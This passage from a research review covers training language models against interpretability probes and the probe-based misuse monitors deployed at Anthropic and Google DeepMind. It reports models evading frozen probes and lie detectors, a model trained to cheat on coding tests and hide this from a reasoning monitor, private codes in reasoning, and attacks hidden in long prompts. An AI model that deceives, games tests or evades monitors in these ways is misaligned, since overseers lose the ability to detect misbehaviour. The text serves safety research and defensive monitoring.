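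The training was meant to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retraction or correction using the activations of a frozen copy of the model. The reward for reinforcement learning depends on these scores and on a language model's judgement of whether the response is legible and on topic. A Gemini model with web search labelled the data used to fit the probes, which cost about a ninetieth as much to run per reward as the Gemini model.

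The full system reduced false statements by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false statements to begin with. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which also improved what followed, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. For the untrained model with the same monitor and inserted corrections, the reduction was about 31%. The 58% reduction therefore requires running the monitor alongside the trained model and making 32 attempts at each correction.

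Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, reports that this training kept working over billions of tokens and that the probe could still detect false statements from the trained model's own activations. A frozen copy therefore seems useful but not sufficient, since Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models evaded a detector that also ran on a frozen copy. The incentives were very different, though, because Cundy and Gleave rewarded an undetected lie more than the truth, while Goodfire's training had no comparable incentive for false claims.

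### Rewarding legible reasoning

A developer who wants a readable model could also reward readability directly, without penalising anything a monitor reports. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) do this in *Monitorability Is Trainable* for the reasoning that many models write before they answer. They reward reasoning for carrying information about the answer, on the theory that a monitor can then use it to predict what the model will do.

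For each prompt the model writes several pairs of reasoning z and output o. The reward for pair i is

r(i) = (1 / length of o(i)) · [log p(o(i) | z(i)) − log(average of p(o(i) | z(k)) over all the pairs k)]

Suppose there are two pairs of reasoning and output, and the first output is a single word. If the word's probability is 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other pair's reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. If the word were equally likely after either piece of reasoning, the reasoning would not help predict the output, and the reward would be 0. The average reward over many samples estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output given the prompt.

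A model could exploit the reward by inventing a private code in which, say, an odd phrase signals a particular answer. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, so existing wording has to keep roughly its old meaning. They also ignore differences among the most informative quarter of the samples, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones.

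The method uses no labels for harm and no feedback from a monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. Anwar and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and cut off its reasoning at various points. A linear probe then predicted from the last token's activation whether the answer would be safe, and language models made the same prediction from the text. Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe cases and its accuracy on unsafe cases.

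| Benchmark | Unsafe answers | Balanced accuracy, better text monitor | Balanced accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

The probe improved on all three benchmarks, although the training never used activations as a target. This is unusual because in the probe-training results above, the signal at best survived, while here training made an unsafe answer easier to predict from the model's activations. The probe would still make far too many mistakes to be used alone. Even at 80.2% accuracy, it misclassifies about a fifth of cases, averaged over the two classes.

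The same training helped repair models that Anwar and colleagues had first taught to hide information. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. After the training, the monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with 3.9% false positives, and the rate of cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. Much of the gain came from the model solving tasks honestly rather than admitting that it had cheated. Most of the remaining cheating stayed hidden. Anwar and colleagues made these models for the experiment, and they leave open whether the gains would survive later training or renewed pressure from a monitor.

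### The dispute over training on internals

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his argument that a developer should train only on a model's final output, because the tools that examine how the model produced it are needed to discover misbehaviour. He argues that training on those tools teaches the model to defeat them, so the developer can no longer detect misbehaviour when detecting it matters most. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect.

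The frozen-probe experiment and the GRPO models with weak lie detectors closely match what Mowshowitz describes. The further claim, that the developer rapidly loses the ability to see what is going on, has not held up as well, because new probes worked after every kind of probe training in these studies. That is reassuring only for misconduct the developer can label. Refitting a harmfulness probe is easy with thousands of labelled answers, but nobody has labelled examples of a kind of deception that no one has noticed yet.

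Training only on outputs can also damage a monitor. Wehner and Fritz found that training against a text classifier damaged their probes more than training against the probes themselves. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on an ordinary coding reward lowered a frozen probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe reached only 0.792. Some of the loss that critics attribute to training on internals may therefore occur in ordinary training too.

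Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about the straightforward use of these methods on language models, but he thinks the danger is greatest when the training signal can alter the representations that the interpretability tool reads. He proposes separating a system's beliefs from its desires and letting the signal change only the desires, as he thinks happens with compassion in the human brain. He concedes that such a system could still learn to repeat a deception that happened to escape detection. Language models have no obvious division between beliefs and desires. A frozen copy offers some of the same protection because training can't change it, but it also has the weakness that Byrnes concedes, as Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models show.

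Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researchers should find out by experiment how useful and how damaging these methods are. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* agrees, and its results support doing that research, because few people could have predicted from first principles that the same loss would fail with a frozen probe and work with an updated one. The results don't support using the method on the most capable models, because the experiments involved models of at most 14 billion parameters and, in the probe-training runs, no more than 50 steps.

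Goodfire goes further and wants to build such methods into training. Its guiding principle is to avoid training a model against what its data teach it, because a model under pressure to learn something tends to find a way around obstacles. This is consistent with the evidence that probe training and lie detectors failed most clearly where the model could score well and keep the unwanted behaviour, while in Goodfire's own test the model had a good alternative. But the principle helps least in the cases that worry critics, where deception earns more reward than honesty.

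### Refitting and held-out monitors

Updating a probe throughout training requires extra computation. In the harmfulness experiments, the linear probe trained for 2,000 more steps after each update to the model, which takes little compute because the probe is small. The labelled texts also have to go through the changed model each time. Running all 1,500 after each of 50 steps would take 75,000 passes through the model, which wrote only 800 answers in the same period. This would require a lot of compute for a large model, though a developer could use fewer texts or update the probe less often.

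The greater harm may be to monitorability. A model can evade a frozen probe with a simple shift that leaves the signal intact for the next probe. If the developer keeps refitting the probe to block such shifts, the model eventually has to change its behaviour or make the property unreadable. The experiments found little sign that the property became unreadable over 50 steps, with two small exceptions. Some later layers became harder to read when new probes were fitted after every step, and training against 16 updated probes lowered one AUROC on Mistral from 0.97 to 0.91. Whether this would continue over thousands of steps is unknown.

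A developer who trains on one monitor therefore needs another that is never used in training. Cundy and Gleave recommend this even when the lie detector is accurate and the KL penalty is strong. Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, for training and keeping slower, more powerful ones for testing before release. It describes the idea as hypothetical and admits that tools built on the same assumptions might fail together. For example, Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes are only a mild test because, although they were trained on different data, they had the same design and read the same layer as the probes used in training. A language model that analyses the activations differently, or a careful examination of behaviour, would be a more independent test.

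Keeping the second monitor out of the loss is also not quite enough, because a developer can still use it to choose which model to keep. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that misbehaves but passes the second monitor, and every other run produces a model that fails it. A developer who repeats the training until a model passes will always end up with one that misbehaves, even though no run was trained on that monitor.

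## What part do internal monitors play in deployed systems?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built probes to detect misuse in live traffic. In their published designs, a probe scores every exchange using almost no extra compute, and a language model examines a small share of them more closely.

### How Anthropic's probe scores an unfinished answer

Constitutional Classifiers++ guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe reads each token's activations from every layer, joined into one vector. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, scoring a token takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

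The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two answers may share a harmless opening, and then only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this.

They first average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one stray token scores 8, the average is about −1.4, so the stray token does not raise an alarm. They then weight each token's contribution to the training loss by its averaged score z(t):

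weight(t) = e^(z(t)/τ) / (sum of e^(z(k)/τ) over all tokens k)

The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Suppose three positions in an answer score −2, 0 and 4. Their weights are about 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. If the answer is harmful, the low score on its opening adds almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can learn to treat the opening as harmless. If the whole answer is harmless, the mistaken 4 dominates the loss and training lowers it sharply. This weighting suits a live monitor, where one false flag can cut off an answer.

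Each change lowered the attack success rate on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, and the two together lowered it most. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. These tests were static, so they provide little evidence about attackers who adapt.

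In deployment, a running average replaces the 16-token window. The system blends each new token's score with the previous average, so it has to store only one number.

### What the probe saves

When the running score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their rankings of attacks agreed less than those of two text classifiers did.

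The table adds two later systems to the earlier comparison of two text-reading systems, and also includes cost and refusals. Cost is relative to the oldest system, which is in the first row. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is a method that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
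| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

In the last two rows, the system with a probe uses roughly an eighth as much compute as the one without. Without the probe, a small classifier reads every exchange and a larger one reads about 10% of them. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, so if the larger one uses 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, for an average of about 0.055 units.

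The probe did not reduce refusals. Both of the newer systems without a probe refused less than the system with one. The often-quoted fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% compares the new system with figures published for an earlier one, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system ran alongside real traffic to measure what it would flag.

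Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. This is a good result, but one discovery is too few to rank the systems. At the oldest system's rate, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal methods against the two-classifier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

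### Why a second stage helps when harm is rare

A second stage eases the base-rate problem described in the first section, because a false alarm at the first stage costs only some computation.

Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a probe escalates 55,000 exchanges, including 95 of the harmful ones. The probe would be useless for blocking users directly. But if a second stage flags 90 of those 95 and 0.7% of the harmless exchanges it receives, the system refuses about 470 exchanges, close to the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured. A single classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.04% on all traffic to wrongly refuse as few harmless exchanges. Only about 19% of the system's refusals would be correct in this example. Cunningham and colleagues do not report what share of real traffic is harmful, so the real share of correct refusals could be much higher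 or lower.

The 0.7% is harder to achieve than it sounds, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are the ones that look most suspicious. If both stages relied on the same cues, the classifier would repeat many of the probe's false alarms.

The system also misses any attack that either stage misses. An attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier, however good the classifier is. The developer can guard against this by lowering the first threshold, so that more exchanges reach the classifier. Doubling the escalation rate to 11% would roughly double the system's computation, to about 7% of the oldest system's. The system would refuse more harmless exchanges only where the classifier also scored them as harmful.

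### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini 2.5 Flash check only the prompt, not the model's answer. Long prompts were the main difficulty, because Gemini accepts about a million tokens and an attacker can hide a short request in a huge amount of harmless code.

Averaging over tokens fails on long prompts with few harmful tokens because the other tokens outnumber them. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, also fails on these prompts. Suppose it gives each of 100 harmful tokens 148 times the weight of any other token. The harmful tokens then have 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 2% in a prompt of 900,000.

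The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then uses ten sets of attention weights to detect different patterns, calculating weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and taking the highest. A related design, MultiMax, takes the highest single-token score for each set of weights. The table shows how several probes performed on long inputs. Only the third probe was trained on long inputs.

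| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long training examples | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but a longer input gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. The windows kept most of the benefit with far fewer false alarms. Training on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

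A developer can make detection much more accurate by changing only the probe. Across all the tests, the typical error fell from 6.4% for the averaged linear probe to 2.5% for the best design. In this error rate, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data, but that typically lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found one that did about as well as the selected probe.

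The selected probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The probe classifies the clear cases at both ends of its scale, and Gemini classifies the uncertain ones in the middle, about 8% of inputs. The error bars overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed.

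All these results are for experimental probes. The paper's main text gives no recall or false-positive rate for the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

### Translating activations into text

Probes detect only what their labels describe. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a move at Anthropic towards monitoring misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. The concern is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

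According to Lindsey, Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses three copies of a language model. The first is frozen and supplies the activations. The second turns an activation into a written description, and the third predicts the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains these two copies together to make the prediction match the original activation.

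A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must carry much of the activation's information. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and the two trained copies could learn to use phrases in ways that mislead human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this.

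Such a tool needs no labelled examples of misconduct, so it might reveal a kind that nobody has thought to label. It needs much more compute than a probe, since a language model has to write each description. Someone, or another model, also has to decide which descriptions justify an alarm, so the false-positive rate and recall of a monitor built on it still need to be measured. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

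### Do deployed systems train the model to be readable?

Neither paper on probes describes training the main model to make its forbidden states easier to detect. Kramár and colleagues fit their probes to the activations Gemini already computes, and Cunningham and colleagues do the same with Claude. Cunningham and colleagues also cite circuit breakers as related work and propose training models to resist disguised requests and answers as future work. The natural language autoencoder also reads a frozen model. The papers do not say whether either company has tried such training separately.

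Gray Swan's Cygnet was a commercial model with trained circuit breakers, but these were meant to disrupt harmful answers. The documented monitors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are evidence for reading models' internal states, but they give no direct evidence about tripwires.

Companies have a practical reason to prefer reading a model's internal states as they are over training the model to make those states easier to detect. A team can replace a probe in a day without changing the model's answers, whereas training with a new separation loss could affect everything the model does, so the team would have to test the whole model again.

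### What a trained tripwire would have to show

A tripwire first has to beat a good ordinary probe on the original model. Kramár and colleagues more than halved their probe's error by redesigning it, so a comparison with an averaged linear probe could make almost any new method look useful. Both monitors should have the same labelled data, choice of layers and amount of tuning. The comparison should also count any loss of ability or extra refusals that the tripwire's training causes.

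Lower cost alone would rarely justify training a tripwire, which would usually also have to catch attacks that the existing system misses. If a tripwire cut escalations to Anthropic's second stage from 5.5% to 1% with the same recall, it would save about four-fifths of that stage's cost. But the system already costs only 3.5% as much as the oldest one, so the saving might not cover retraining and retesting the main model.

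The developer should measure recall at the false-positive rate the monitor will have in use. A rate of about 5% can be acceptable for a first-stage monitor, but one that stops answers on its own may need 0.05%. A small test set cannot measure the lower rate reliably. At 0.05%, 10,000 harmless exchanges produce about five false alarms, and chance often changes that by two or more. With 200,000 exchanges, the expected number is 100, give or take about 10. The harmless examples should include very long inputs and borderline prompts. Measuring recall also takes a large sample, since a monitor that catches all of 100 harmful examples could still miss about 3% of such cases.

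Adaptive testers should spend as much effort on the ordinary probe as on the tripwire. Human testing is slow at this level of security. At the rate testers found vulnerabilities in the two-classifier system, they would need over a million queries to find ten. Automation may make larger tests practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system meant to match or exceed the combined findings of the company's hundreds of bounty participants. Anthropic compared the system with the participants on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026 and declared the goal met in October.

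The developer has to repeat all of this after every update, with new attacks as well as stored prompts, because an update can shift scores or weaken the trained signature. The developer should also fit an ordinary probe to each updated model. If the tripwire no longer outperforms the probe, the developer can switch to the probe while deciding whether to repeat the training.
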